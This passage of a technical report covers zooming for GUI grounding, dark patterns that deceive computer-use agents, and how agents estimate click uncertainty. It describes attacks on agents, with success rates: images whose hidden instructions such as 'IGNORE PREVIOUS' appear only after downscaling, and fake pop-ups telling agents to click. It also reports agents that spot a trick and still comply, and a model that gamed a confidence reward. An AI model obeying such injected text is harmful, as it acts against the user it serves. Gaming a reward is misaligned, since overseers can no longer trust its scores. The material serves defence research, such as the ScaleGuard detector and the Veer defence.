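Zooming on every step can waste time and even lower accuracy. When Tang and colleagues applied DiMo-GUI to ScreenSpot-V2, accuracy fell from 81.8% to 77.2%, and the running time rose from 36 minutes to 6 hours and 43 minutes. But Wu and colleagues report gains on the same benchmark, from 82.5% to 85.7% for OS-Atlas-7B and from 87.6% to 89.2% for UGround-V1-7B. The results may differ because the models or settings did. Zooming helped far less on these simple screens than on ScreenSpot-Pro, so an agent that works mainly with large buttons may not benefit from it.

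UI-Zoomer, the method that Tang and colleagues propose, zooms only when the model seems unsure:

1. The model answers the same question eight times, with some randomness, and gives a box around the target each time.
2. If the boxes overlap well and the model assigned its answers high probabilities, the method accepts the box that agrees with the most others.
3. Otherwise, it discards the quarter of the boxes farthest from the middle of the group and crops around the rest. The more they disagree, the larger the crop, with a minimum side of 512 pixels.
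4. The model answers once more, on the crop.

On ScreenSpot-Pro, this method raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score from 27.6% to 41.0%, UI-Venus-7B's from 50.0% to 61.8% and UI-Venus-72B's from 59.2% to 67.8%. Little of the gain came from adapting the crop to the disagreement. For UI-Venus-7B, a fixed crop at a ratio of 0.3 scored 61.4%, while a looser one at 0.8 scored 55.2%. The researchers also tuned the threshold for zooming separately for each model and benchmark, so a developer may see smaller gains on new software. The method fails on dense rows of similar icons, and it doesn't zoom if all eight answers confidently agree on the wrong button.

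Using the target's size to decide when to zoom takes less computation. *AdaZoom-GUI* (2026) has the model draw a box around its first answer and adds a second pass only if the box is small. This avoids zooming in on large buttons, but it also skips the zoom when the model has wrongly picked a large element instead of a small target.

Wang, Jing and colleagues measured how small a target has to be for cropping to help. In Qwen3-VL, one visual token covers 32 by 32 pixels. Cropping raised accuracy by 8 to 11 points when the target's shorter side spanned less than one token, but brought no significant gain when it spanned two or more. In the shrunken 4K screenshot, the 16-pixel checkbox spans about a fifth of one of Claude's patches, so it would be a clear case for zooming if Claude behaves similarly.

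### Why targeted crops help when tiles do not

Anthropic reported in May 2026 that splitting a screenshot into quadrants or other regions and sending them separately didn't improve Claude's click accuracy. In the same guidance, it recommended zoom for dense interfaces. Both techniques can show small elements with more pixels, so the extra pixels alone can't explain why Anthropic recommends zoom but found no improvement from splitting.

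Wang, Jing and colleagues separately varied the size of the image and how much of the screen it showed, and compared Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy with its accuracy on the normal full screenshot.

| What the model saw | Change on ScreenSpot-Pro | Change on ScreenSpot-V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole screen, enlarged | +0.4 points | −0.7 points |
| Crop, not enlarged | +8.1 points | −3.5 points |
| Crop, enlarged to four times its area | +10.7 points | −2.6 points |

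Enlarging the whole screen made a typical target about 1.7 times as wide, but neither of the small changes in accuracy was statistically significant. Cropping without enlarging helped a great deal on crowded screens, mainly because it left fewer wrong elements to choose from. On the simpler screens, the targets were already large enough, and cropping removed useful context.

Qwen3-VL accepts most of these screenshots at close to full size, so they lose little detail. When a harness shrinks a 4K screen to 1,280 pixels wide, a crop also restores lost detail, so the extra pixels probably matter more than they did here.

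Tiling resembles enlarging the whole screen. The model gets more pixels, but every competing button is still somewhere in the tiles. A targeted crop uses a first look at the whole screen to rule most of them out. Tiling also creates two problems of its own:

- The borders fall at fixed places, so they can cut a button in half or separate a checkbox from its label.
- With four tiles, usually three don't contain the target. If the model examines each tile on its own, it has to recognise this and decline to click. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 0% on 54 instructions whose target wasn't on the screen, which earned credit only for declining.

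Anthropic doesn't explain its result or publish figures for it, so this explanation is an inference from a different model. The explanation suggests that tiling would work better if the agent picked one tile and discarded the others, which would amount to a coarse zoom.

### When the first crop is in the wrong place

A crop can only help if it contains the target. With MAI-UI's half-width window on a 4K screen, a target more than 960 pixels to the left or right of the first guess falls outside the crop, unless the edge of the screen has shifted the window. In DiMo-GUI, each later crop lies inside the previous one, so once a crop misses the target, the remaining rounds can only choose among wrong elements. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot go back or recover from early mistakes. The stopping rule doesn't catch these mistakes either, because two nearby answers can both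 be on the wrong button.

In one test by Wang, Jing and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-8B failed on 618 of the 1,581 ScreenSpot-Pro targets even after a crop around the first guess was enlarged to four times its area. The crop missed the target in 296 of these cases, about half. In the other 322, the crop contained the target but the model chose something else.

AdaGround, the paper's own method, is designed to recover from both kinds of failure. It runs two zoom procedures with different crops. If their answers differ, it draws a red circle at each position, prompts the model to judge whether the circle is on the target, and keeps the answer with the higher probability of "yes". If even that probability is too low, the method crosses out the rejected position on the full screenshot and starts again.

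Used alone, the two procedures were right on 63.5% and 59.6% of the ScreenSpot-Pro targets, but at least one was right on 68.9%, so choosing between their answers can raise accuracy. When one answer was right and the other wrong, the model chose correctly in 177 of 227 cases. However, because the model checks its own work, it may confirm a wrong click if it mistakes one icon for another.

The checks are also expensive. These figures are for Qwen3-VL-8B, with calls made one after another on a single graphics processor:

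| Benchmark | Method | Accuracy | Calls | Visual tokens | Time per target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenSpot-Pro | Full screenshot only | 51.3% | 1 | 5,400 | 4.7 s |
| ScreenSpot-Pro | One fixed crop | 63.5% | 2 | 9,100 | 7.3 s |
| ScreenSpot-Pro | AdaGround | 66.2% | 12.5 | 31,900 | 24.9 s |
| ScreenSpot-V2 | Full screenshot only | 92.1% | 1 | 2,700 | 1.8 s |
| ScreenSpot-V2 | One fixed crop | 91.9% | 2 | 6,000 | 4.2 s |
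| ScreenSpot-V2 | AdaGround | 91.9% | 11.8 | 21,000 | 14.9 s |

On the crowded screens, the single crop gained 12 points and took less than 3 extra seconds. AdaGround gained less than 3 points beyond that and took another 18 seconds. On the simple screens, neither did better than the full screenshot.

### When the crop leaves out what matters

Even a perfectly placed crop can remove the information that identifies the target. Suppose a settings page lists five backup drives, each with its name at the left end of its row and a Remove button at the right. In the full screenshot, the model can follow the row from the name to the button, but a tight crop around the buttons shows several identical Remove buttons and no names.

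Wang, Jing and colleagues tested how much perfect placement would help by centring an unenlarged crop on the correct target. Qwen3-VL-8B had missed 787 ScreenSpot-Pro targets on the full screenshot. With the crop, it hit only 287 of those and missed 50 that it had previously hit, which works out to an accuracy of about 65%.

Spreadsheets are hard to crop because an instruction such as "click cell C12" relies on the column letters at the top and the row numbers at the left. Qwen3-VL-8B found 15 of 20 such cells on the full screenshot but 13 with AdaGround's zooming, and the larger Qwen3-VL-32B went from 17 of 23 to 13. The samples are small, but a drop is what one would expect when the headers are outside the crop. For these cells, AdaGround locates the column header and the row header separately and clicks where they meet.

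Describing a button by its position can cause a similar problem. Anthropic recommends distinguishing similar buttons this way, as in "the blue Submit button in the bottom-right of the form". If the second pass shows only a crop, its bottom-right corner may be a different part of the form. Claude's zoom is safer here because the full screenshot normally stays in the conversation with the zoomed image. A developer using a fixed two-pass crop can get a similar effect by sending both images in the second pass or making the crop wide enough to include row labels and headings.

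A missing warning is more dangerous, because the agent can click accurately and still do harm. An agent might zoom in on the checkbox and the Save button and crop out a warning at the top of the window that saving will delete older backups. It can then carry out the instruction without seeing any reason to stop. Keeping the full screenshot helps only partly, since the warning may be too small to read there.

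A harness can guard against this by capturing the entire dialog at full resolution before any click that is hard to undo. Capturing a dialog of 1,200 by 800 pixels this way uses 1,247 tokens on Claude.

Zooming can't recover content missing from the original screenshot, such as a dropdown menu on a web page. In such cases, Anthropic recommends using the keyboard, running JavaScript or changing the page's underlying structure.

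Capturing the whole desktop would also bring the menu into view. Developers can give Claude both Anthropic's browser tool and its desktop tool in the same request, but each tool has its own coordinate frame. Claude therefore has to use the desktop tool for any click it plans on the desktop screenshot.

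## Deceptive interface elements and images that change when resized

Some interfaces contain deceptive elements, designed to make the user or agent take an action they did not intend. Researchers call such a design a dark pattern when the operator of the website or app builds it in. For example, a shop might add a warranty to every order unless the customer unticks a box. The screen usually contains a clue to the deception, but it is often small and faint, so shrinking the screenshot can make the clue unreadable while the deceptive element stays legible.

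### Small cues and large bait

Suppose an agent is buying a printer on a 4K screen, and the harness shrinks each screenshot to 1,280 by 720, a third of the original width. The sizes below are illustrative.

| Cue | On the screen | In the screenshot | What the agent may do without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ad" label beside a search result | 12 px high | 4 px | Open the advertisement as if it were the best match |
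| A "1" in place of an "l" in a web address | 12 px high | 4 px | Enter card details on a lookalike site |
| Tick in the box for a warranty | 16 px box | 5 px | Take the box for empty, leave it and buy the warranty |
| Grey print about automatic renewal | 11 px high | under 4 px | Start a subscription the user didn't want |
| Faint × in the corner of a pop-up | 12 px wide | 4 px | Press "Continue", the only button it can see |

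When a screenshot is reduced to a third of its width and height, a "Continue" button of 300 by 60 pixels shrinks to 100 by 20 and is still easy to read. Faint cues are more likely to be lost than dark ones. Averaging leaves a one-pixel vertical stroke only a third as dark, so a grey stroke at 40% of the darkness of black fades to 13%, which is barely distinguishable from a white page.

Milder shrinking does much less damage. The 12-pixel "Ad" label on a 1,920 by 1,080 screen is still about 9 pixels high in the shrunken screenshot that a standard-tier Claude model receives.

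A screenshot of only the web page leaves out the browser's address bar, so the agent can't check the address at any resolution. The harness can read the address from the browser and send it to the model as text. It can also compare the address with a list of expected sites, which would catch an altered letter in the address even if the model missed it.

Low resolution could also protect an agent by hiding the deception. *SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research which found that agents can obey malicious instructions in fine print. An agent couldn't follow those instructions if the screenshot's resolution were too low for it to read them. The overall effect of resolution on deception therefore has to be measured.

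### How often agents fall for dark patterns

*DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) contains 600 generated web tasks, each with a dark pattern, and 100 more from real websites. Agents completed about 99% or more of the generated tasks when the dark pattern was absent. When it was present, four models in a simple harness fell for it in 71% to 79% of attempts, and two ready-made agents did so in 60% and 68%. People fell for it in 31%.

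The generated tasks may be unusually hard, because the researchers used a trial agent's results to make the dark patterns more effective. But the agents did little better on the real websites, where the dark patterns worked in 55% to 71% of attempts.

Guo and colleagues inserted dark patterns into 55 live consumer websites and gave five agents and 29 people tasks to do on them. Both groups avoided preselected options, trick wording and hidden information less than half the time. They avoided several patterns that were more obvious, such as guilt-inducing language and fake signs of popularity, more than 85% of the time.

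The people fell for the same patterns in an ordinary browser, without a shrunken screenshot. They could have seen the details but didn't look closely enough, and the same may be true of the agents. Small cues could still be decisive, since preselected options and hidden information rely on details that are easy to overlook.

The two studies' results differ on fake popularity, which worked on agents in 60% to 94% of attempts in *DECEPTICON*, possibly because some of its tasks leave the choice open. When the task is to buy the "best" air fryer, for example, a claim that many people bought a product can look like useful evidence. A single susceptibility rate is therefore a poor guide to how an agent will do on a different kind of task.

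Capable agents can be more susceptible to dark patterns than weak ones. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025) tested six agents on TrickyArena, a set of four imitation websites, and found that single dark patterns worked 41% of the time on average. The two most susceptible agents, at 72% and 69%, were also among the best at completing ordinary tasks. Some of the weaker agents avoided being deceived because they never reached the checkout.

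A low deception rate can be a sign of incompetence. In *Don't Click That* (Zhang, Hua and colleagues, 2026), the small model Qwen3-VL-4B fell for deceptive elements in only 2% of tasks, but it completed only 6.5%. Lower resolution could also produce a misleadingly low deception rate, because an agent that can't find the Buy button can't complete a purchase, even one with an unwanted warranty added.

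Newer models remain vulnerable to dark patterns. Yang, Cheng and Xie (2026), in *Before Acting, Change the State*, tested an agent based on GPT-5.6-Luna on TrickyArena. Without a defence, the agent fell for 29.5% of single dark patterns. When a task contained several, at least one worked in 54.4% of cases.

### How much a visible label helps

*Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups* (Zhang, Yu and Yang, 2024) provides the best available clue to how much a legible label matters. The researchers added fake pop-ups to what agents saw, each with a phrase related to the task, an instruction to click at certain coordinates and a fake "OK" button. On average, agents based on five models from 2024 clicked the pop-ups in 86% of the steps in which pop-ups appeared.

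The researchers then varied the pop-ups. These results are for an agent that used GPT-4-Turbo and saw only screenshots:

| Pop-up | Steps in which the agent clicked it |
|---|---|
| Standard | 93.3% |
| "ADVERTISEMENT" in place of "OK" | 66.5% |
| Half the size | 87.4% |
| No text | 2.4% |
| "Please click here" in place of exact coordinates | 11.3% |

The advertisement label lowered the click rate by 27 percentage points, so an agent could lose some protection if shrinking made the label illegible. But the label's own effect was probably smaller, because adding it also removed the fake "OK" button. The researchers read the reasoning from 50 successful attacks on screenshot-only agents, and about half of the explanations mentioned that button. They also doubt that advertisement notices would help much in practice, because real ones are usually in small type.

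The pop-up with no text almost never worked, so the agent was responding to the words. Zhang, Yu and Yang assume that smaller pop-ups will keep working as long as their text is readable. If so, very low resolution would weaken the attack, but an attacker can use large letters. An advertiser who has to include a disclosure has an incentive to make it small, and low resolution could then make it unreadable to the agent.

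The low rate for "Please click here" is probably out of date. The researchers attribute it to the agent's difficulty in locating the pop-up, and models have become much better at locating screen elements since 2024.

### Agents that notice the trick and still comply

A sharper screenshot won't help an agent that reads a deceptive element correctly but still does what the element's designer wanted. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested six agents on 16 dark patterns and examined their stated reasoning. In one task, two of the agents noticed a pre-ticked box that allowed the site to share the user's information. One left it ticked, saying it was "already checked, so I don't need to interact with that one". In another task, an agent based on Claude 3.7 noticed a duplicate item in the cart but still went on to the checkout. Of the people who did that task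 on their own, 70% avoided the trap.

*DECEPTICON* has similar cases. One agent identified a question with a double negative as deceptive, decided not to share personal data, and then chose the answer that shared it. In the air fryer task, a pop-up urged the agent to buy "Air Fryer B" before it sold out. With a small reasoning budget, Gemini 2.5 Flash dismissed the pop-up as marketing and picked another product. With a larger reasoning budget, it also closed the pop-up, but later treated the slogan as a clue to the product's quality and bought Air Fryer B.

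Cuvin and colleagues also tried warning the agents. For each task, the harness named the category of dark pattern on the page, described its usual forms and explained how to avoid it. The experiment assumed a perfect detector, so the warning was always correct. The warnings reduced the dark patterns' effectiveness by an average of 28.6%, but many still worked. A clearer screenshot is unlikely to protect an agent that falls for a trick the harness has just described.

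Many of the agents in these studies used information other than screenshots. The simple harness in *DECEPTICON* sent text along with each labelled screenshot. One of the TrickyArena agents used only the page's code and accessibility tree and fell for 15% of the dark patterns, so screenshot resolution can't explain those failures.

Sometimes the agent doesn't make a wrong click at all. Yang and colleagues give the example of a shop that adds a warranty to the cart without asking. Pressing the checkout button is the correct next step, but it also buys the warranty. Their defence, Veer, works as follows:

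1. It derives from the user's original instruction what the user has authorised.
2. Before each action, it predicts the result, taking into account the current page and earlier steps.
3. If the result would include something the user didn't authorise, it plans how to change the page first, for example by removing the warranty.
4. It carries out the plan, checking the page after each step, and then returns control to the agent.

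In the TrickyArena tests with GPT-5.6-Luna, Veer reduced the success rate of dark patterns from 29.5% to 4.5% in tasks with one dark pattern, and from 54.4% to 14.7% in tasks with several.

The defence in *Don't Click That* instead uses a second model to check whether each proposed click would land on a deceptive element, given the screenshot, the task and the click's coordinates. During training, the penalty for approving a deceptive click was ten times the basic penalty for rejecting a legitimate one. For the agent UI-TARS-1.5-7B, the checker reduced the share of tasks that ended in deception from 23.5% to 1.5% and raised the share of completed tasks from 43.5% to 58.0%.

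Both defences depend on the evidence available to them. A checker that receives the same shrunken screenshot as the agent may miss the same faint tick. A harness can reduce this risk by giving the checker a full-resolution capture of the form or cart, or the checkbox's state from the accessibility tree.

A person watching the agent can see the original screen but may not look at the right part of it. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, 22 people completed some tasks alone and supervised recordings of OpenAI's Operator agent on others. They avoided harmful default settings in 80% of cases when supervising and 33% when working alone. For hidden information, the rates were only 33% and 20%. When supervising, they tended to focus on whatever the agent had selected, and they reported noticing fewer dark patterns overall.

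### Is low resolution part of the problem?

Low resolution could plausibly make agents easier to deceive, but no published study seems to have varied screenshot resolution while an agent faced dark patterns. The closest experiment halved the size of the pop-ups, but they contained large text and the rest of the page stayed the same. The TrickyArena study examines whether a dark pattern's design matters and whether agents that use images respond differently, but resolution isn't among its research questions.

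Cuvin and colleagues describe three common ways agents fail. Agents overlook the dark pattern, believe what it claims, or recognise it and then reason badly. Better images could help mainly when agents overlook the pattern, but the researchers don't report how often each failure occurred.

*When Charts Deceive Web Agents* (2026) pairs tasks that have the same workflow, available actions and scoring, and differ only in whether the chart is misleading. A similar design would suit a test of resolution, which could present the same page at two screenshot sizes, both with and without a dark pattern. The test would also have to record how many tasks the agent completed, to separate agents that avoided the dark pattern from those that failed before reaching it.

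### How resizing can make content appear

Resizing can also add something to an image that isn't visible at full size. Take a row of 12 pixels that alternate between white and black, and shrink it in different ways:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| None | white, black, white, black, and so on for 12 pixels |
| Keep every third pixel | white, black, white, black |
| Keep every fourth pixel | white, white, white |
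| Average each group of four | grey, grey, grey |

Keeping every third pixel produces stripes that each take up three times as much of the row as the originals. Keeping every fourth produces a solid white row, although half of the original was black. These false patterns are called aliasing. Averaging the pixels avoids it here and gives an even grey.

Averaging can also reveal hidden content. Up close, a photo mosaic of a face looks like a collection of small pictures, but from across the room the face is visible. Shrinking such an image works much like stepping back, because it blends away fine detail and leaves the broad areas of light and dark. Large letters hidden under a busy texture can become readable this way even when the software resizes the image properly.

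In both cases, a person looking at the screen and a model looking at the resized screenshot can see different things.

### From wrong labels to hidden instructions

Researchers first studied images that change when resized as a way to fool image classifiers, which assign a label to a picture. *Chameleon* (Zeeshan and Satti, 2025) summarises two early studies. In 2019, Xiao and colleagues showed that shrinking an image with common software libraries could change what it appeared to show, and used this to mislead image-recognition models, including commercial cloud services. In 2020, Quiring and colleagues traced the weakness to the way resizing software combines blending pixels with discarding them. As the toy row shows, discarding pixels without enough blending lets a small fraction of them determine the result.

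These attacks usually aimed to make a model name the wrong object. Vision-language models can read text in an image and may act on it, which made a different attack possible. Prompt injection is text or an image in the agent's surroundings that the model wrongly follows as an instruction. In August 2025, the security company Trail of Bits demonstrated images containing hidden instructions that became visible when production AI systems shrank the images.

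*Chameleon*, published in December 2025, automated the process by repeatedly adjusting an image according to the model's answers. This method needs only ordinary access to the model, whereas the adversarial noise described earlier required access to a model's weights. Zeeshan and Satti tested it on Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the abstract, they report a success rate of 84.5%, compared with 32.1% for attacks that don't adapt, but in the results section they report 87% and 91% for two versions of the method.

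These figures are weak evidence about computer-use agents. The experiment used 20 images and one model, and it counted both unintended classifications and other unintended responses. The results also don't include the same altered images at full size, so they can't show how much of the effect came from resizing.

### Hidden text at four sizes

Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, compared how four commercial models described the same images before and after shrinking. They generated 300 images of 512 by 512 pixels by combining 30 short hidden texts, such as "IGNORE PREVIOUS", with 10 kinds of textured scene. They asked the models to describe each image and any text in it. An attack succeeded only if the model reported the hidden text in the smaller image but not in the full-size one. Another model judged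 this by comparing the descriptions with the hidden text.

The table gives success rates in percent.

| Size after shrinking | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen3.5-Plus | Gemini 3 Flash | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 60.3 | 57.7 | 62.7 | 54.3 | 58.75 |
| 128 × 128 | 15.3 | 30.7 | 17.7 | 7.0 | 17.68 |
| 224 × 224 | at most 10.7 | at most 10.7 | at most 10.7 | at most 10.7 | 6.85 |
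| 336 × 336 | at most 10.7 | at most 10.7 | at most 10.7 | at most 10.7 | 5.60 |

The effect was strong when the image shrank to an eighth of its width and mostly disappeared at two-thirds. Some of the remaining successes may be chance, because a model can overlook text on one attempt and find it on the next. Testing each model twice on the full-size image would have shown how often this happens, but the researchers don't report such a test.

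Success here means only that the model read the text. To test whether agents would act on it, Zhao, Ji and colleagues put the images on a web page with several harmless controls and ten that represented an attacker's goals. The table shows the share of trials in which each agent explicitly reported the hidden text and the share in which it took an action that served the attacker.

| Agent | Reported the text, baseline | Reported the text, attack | Harmful action, baseline | Harmful action, attack |
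|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 37.33% | 67.67% | 2.33% | 4.00% |
| GPT-4o | 12.67% | 30.33% | 1.67% | 3.67% |

About 4% of the attack trials ended in compromised behaviour. With 300 images, the increases over the baseline were five cases for Gemini and six for GPT-4o, few enough that chance could explain them. The researchers say the results don't show reliable hijacking of agents.

The test also favoured the attacker, because the agent had instructions to look for hidden text in the image and to use the page's controls to complete the task. In normal use, an agent filling in a form has no such reason to search a decorative picture for messages.

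The page itself displayed the image at 512 by 512 pixels, not 64 by 64, in a browser window of 1,920 by 1,080. If GPT-4o resized a screenshot of that window in the same way as GPT-5, the image would have been about 364 pixels wide. At the nearest size in the earlier experiment, 336 pixels, the average success rate was only 5.60%. The request to look for hidden text may therefore have contributed more to the agents' reports than the resizing did.

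### The sizes that real agents use

A harness normally shrinks the whole screen, so a picture on a web page shrinks by the same factor as everything else. For a picture that is 512 pixels wide on the screen, common settings give these widths:

| Screen and screenshot | Width of the picture | Average success at the nearest tested sizes |
|---|---|---|
| 1,920 × 1,080, not resized | 512 px | Text not reported, by definition |
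| 1,920 × 1,080 to 1,456 × 819 (Claude, standard tier) | 388 px | 5.60% at 336 px |
| 4K to 2,576 × 1,449 (Claude, high-resolution tier) | 343 px | 5.60% at 336 px |
| 4K to 1,280 × 720 | 171 px | 17.68% at 128 px, 6.85% at 224 px |
| 4K to 512 × 288 (GPT-6 Astra, "low") | 68 px | 58.75% at 64 px |

At the sizes that Anthropic and OpenAI recommend for computer use, these particular images would rarely work. The main exception in the table is GPT-6 Astra's "low" setting, which OpenAI advises against for this purpose. The comparison is approximate because the researchers resized each picture on its own, while an agent sees it as part of a larger page.

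The result also doesn't prove that moderate shrinking is safe. The researchers selected and trained for images that worked at 64 by 64, then tested the same images at other sizes, so the experiment doesn't show how well an attack designed for a milder reduction would work.

Older screenshots may be more vulnerable to this attack than the current one. GUIPruner, a token-reduction method, can shrink the oldest screenshot in an agent's history to 18% of its width. A 512-pixel-wide image in that screenshot would then be about 92 pixels wide, between the two sizes at which the attack worked best. Hidden text could therefore appear in the shrunken copy even if it was invisible when the screenshot was current. Nobody seems to have tested whether this happens.

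A developer can remove the mismatch by sending the screenshot at its original size, if the model accepts it without resizing. Otherwise, the harness should save the exact image it sends, because the full-size screenshot may look harmless to anyone investigating a strange action.

A filter for prompt injection also needs to examine the resized image. In its May 2026 guidance, Anthropic warns that screenshots can contain hidden text, manipulated images and deceptive elements. Its official computer use tool comes with prompt-injection classifiers by default, but developers who build their own tools have to request access to them.

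### Looking for text that appears only in small copies

Zhao, Ji and colleagues first tried ordinary image processing as a defence. Without a defence, the attack succeeded 68% of the time on a set of 100 images with the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Blurring, JPEG compression, random masking and two other treatments left the rate between 67% and 69%. These treatments mainly remove fine detail, so they would have little effect if the hidden letters consist of broad areas of light and dark.

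The ScaleGuard detector compares an image with smaller copies of itself. It makes nine copies, using three sizes (256, 128 and 64 pixels) and three resizing methods, and looks for text in each. ScaleGuard rejects the image if text appears consistently in the small copies but is absent from the full-size image. This applies the more general idea that a model's answer should stay the same when the image size changes.

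| Test | Attack images | Success without ScaleGuard | Success with ScaleGuard | Harmless images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attack | 70 | 61.4% | 24.3% | 0 of 70 |
| Attackers who adapted once | 40 | 42.5% | 15.0% | 0 of 40 |

For the second test, the researchers retrained the image generator on examples that had escaped the detector. This lowered the share of images that ScaleGuard rejected from 40.0% to 27.5%. The attack's success rates were lower in the second test, but the two tests used different images, so this doesn't show that adapting weakened the attack. A real attacker could adapt to the detector more than once.

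The figures depend on how strictly one judges whether a model has recovered the hidden text. When a second judge required an exact match, ScaleGuard reduced success from 15.7% to 5.7% in the first test and from 17.5% to 7.5% in the second. The second reduction was too small to be statistically significant with 40 images.

The detector rejected none of the 70 harmless images, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 4%. Even at 1%, an agent that takes 50 screenshots would have about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm, if the errors are independent. The detector must examine ten views of every image, and the researchers don't report how long this takes. They also tested it on generated scenes, not on screenshots full of ordinary text.

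Checking every screenshot this way may therefore be impractical. A harness could instead check only pictures from untrusted sources, such as advertisements and email attachments, and only when it has to shrink them heavily.

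## Detecting when the agent sees too poorly to act

An agent sees well enough to act when the chance of error is acceptable for the action it is about to take. A blurry screenshot may be good enough for scrolling, where a mistake wastes a few seconds, but not for a payment. A harness therefore needs an estimate of the chance of error and a limit for each kind of action. If the estimate is above the limit, the agent should abstain, which means looking again, asking the user or stopping.

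Four kinds of check can contribute to the estimate:

| Check | What it needs | Extra cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image measures | The sizes of the screen, the screenshot and the target | Almost none | A clear image that the model misunderstands |
| Model uncertainty | Token probabilities, repeated answers or a stated confidence | From nothing to dozens of model calls | Errors the model makes consistently |
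| A second view | A zoomed or rescaled capture | At least one model call | Errors that both views produce |
| A second source | The accessibility tree, the page's code or text recognition | Usually no model call | Missing or misleading labels |

### Measuring the image

The most useful image measure is probably the size of the target, or the height of its text, in the image the model sees. The harness calculates this by multiplying the size on the screen by the scale factor. If the server does the resizing, the harness has to work out the scale factor first. Anthropic publishes a function for this, and developers can use its token-counting service to check whether an image would be resized before they run the model.

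The harness can get the element's size by looking up the proposed click in the accessibility tree. Without a tree, it can ask the model to draw a box around the target, but if the model has picked the wrong element, the box will show the size of the wrong element.

Sharpness is harder to judge. Common measures are based on how abruptly brightness changes between neighbouring pixels, so a nearly blank settings page scores low even when it is perfectly sharp. The harness can probably judge it better by shrinking the area around the click to the resolution the model sees, enlarging it again and comparing it with the original capture. A large difference means that resizing removed detail there. The harness can also record its own compression quality setting, but this won't reveal damage from a remote desktop's video stream.

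No published study seems to give limits for these measures that hold across models. The closest figure comes from the AdaGround tests, where cropping helped Qwen3-VL-8B when the target's shorter side was under 32 pixels, the width of one visual token. Developers can find a limit for another model by shrinking the same screenshots in steps and noting where accuracy starts to drop.

An image-quality measure catches only the kind of damage it was designed for. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, tested two small open models on food photographs with six kinds of damage. Qwen2-VL-2B stayed at 87% accuracy or higher under JPEG compression, blur, glare, tilting and loss of resolution, but fell to 22% on very dark, noisy images. A check for only blur or compression could have passed those images. The results for resolution don't carry over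 to screenshots, because a checkbox takes up much less of the image than a plate of food does.

### Asking the model how sure it is

A confidence score is useful if it is well calibrated, meaning that clicks with 90% confidence are correct about 90% of the time. It is also useful if it ranks clicks well, meaning that correct clicks usually score higher than incorrect ones, even if the scores are all too high. Researchers measure ranking with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct click has a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Random scores give an AUROC of about 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

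The simplest method is to ask the model to rate its own actions, but this fails on many open models. In *How Many Pixels Is a Digit Worth?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) asked three open agents to rate their clicks on ScreenSpot-Pro from 1 to 10. The ratings predicted which clicks were correct slightly worse than guessing would, with an AUROC between 0.40 and 0.46.

Training can improve the stated number. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Trustworthy GUI Grounding via Self-Critiqued Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model called HyperClick to give a confidence with every click. It earned one reward for using the right format, one for hitting the target and one for the confidence:

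confidence reward = 1 − (stated confidence − target confidence)²

The target confidence is 0 for a miss. For a hit, it is 1 at the centre of the element and falls towards the edges. A miss with a stated confidence of 0.9 therefore receives a reward of 0.19, while a miss with 0.1 receives 0.99. When the researchers used this reward alone, the model learned to give wrong answers with zero confidence, and its accuracy fell to 2.1%.

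On ScreenSpot-Pro, HyperClick-7B had a calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) of 0.249, compared with 0.481 to 0.631 for three other models. Its confidence was therefore still off by about 25 percentage points on average. That confidence isn't meant as a probability. With the settings used, a correct click at the middle of a button's edge has a target confidence of only 0.14. Zhang and colleagues haven't extended the method to planning, so the confidence applies to the position of a click and not to whether the click is a good idea.

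### Reading the probabilities of the digits

Many agents write a click as two numbers, one digit at a time. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible digit, and the harness can use these probabilities to measure the model's uncertainty.

PACE, a method by Li and colleagues, calculates the entropy of each digit in a predicted click coordinate. Entropy is high when the model spreads probability evenly across the possible digits. PACE weights the hundreds, tens and units digits 100 to 10 to 1, because an error in a higher digit moves the click further. Changing x = 502 to 602 probably moves the click to another element, while changing it to 508 may leave it on the same button.

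In one example, a correct click had an almost certain hundreds digit and a very uncertain units digit, while a wrong click had the opposite pattern. Averaging the digits' entropies equally gave the correct click a higher uncertainty score than the wrong one (1.41 against 0.92), while PACE gave it a much lower score (0.35 against 1.90).

PACE reached an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.90 on the three agents and needed no extra model calls. When the agent EvoCUA-8B skipped the half of its clicks with the lowest PACE scores, it avoided 78.6% of its wrong clicks on ScreenSpot-Pro. Of the clicks it still made, 19% were wrong.

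Raising the confidence threshold for accepting a click doesn't always make an agent more reliable. For UI-TARS-7B-DPO, 63.5% of the most confident 20% of clicks were right, but only 40.5% of the most confident 5% were.

Averaging the probabilities over the whole response is a poor substitute, because most of the text has nothing to do with where to click. With this average, MAI-UI-8B's confidence fell only from 95.2% on the simpler ScreenSpot-V2 screens to 93.9% on ScreenSpot-Pro, while its accuracy fell from 94.5% to 49.4%.

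PACE only works with models that write each digit as a separate token on a fixed scale. It also needs the token probabilities, which developers often don't have for commercial models.

### Repeating the click

Another way to measure uncertainty is to ask the model for the same click several times, with some randomness in sampling, and measure how far apart the answers are. This works with any model that returns coordinates.

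*SafeGround* (Wang, Fan and Wang, 2026) uses ten clicks per decision. It groups nearby clicks into regions and combines three measures: how narrowly the leading region beats the second, how evenly the clicks spread over all regions, and how far they are from concentrating in one. A simplified version of the third measure is 1 minus the sum of each region's squared share of the clicks. If nine clicks land on "Delete" and one on "Duplicate", the result is 1 − (0.81 + 0.01) = 0.18. If five land on each, it is 0.5.

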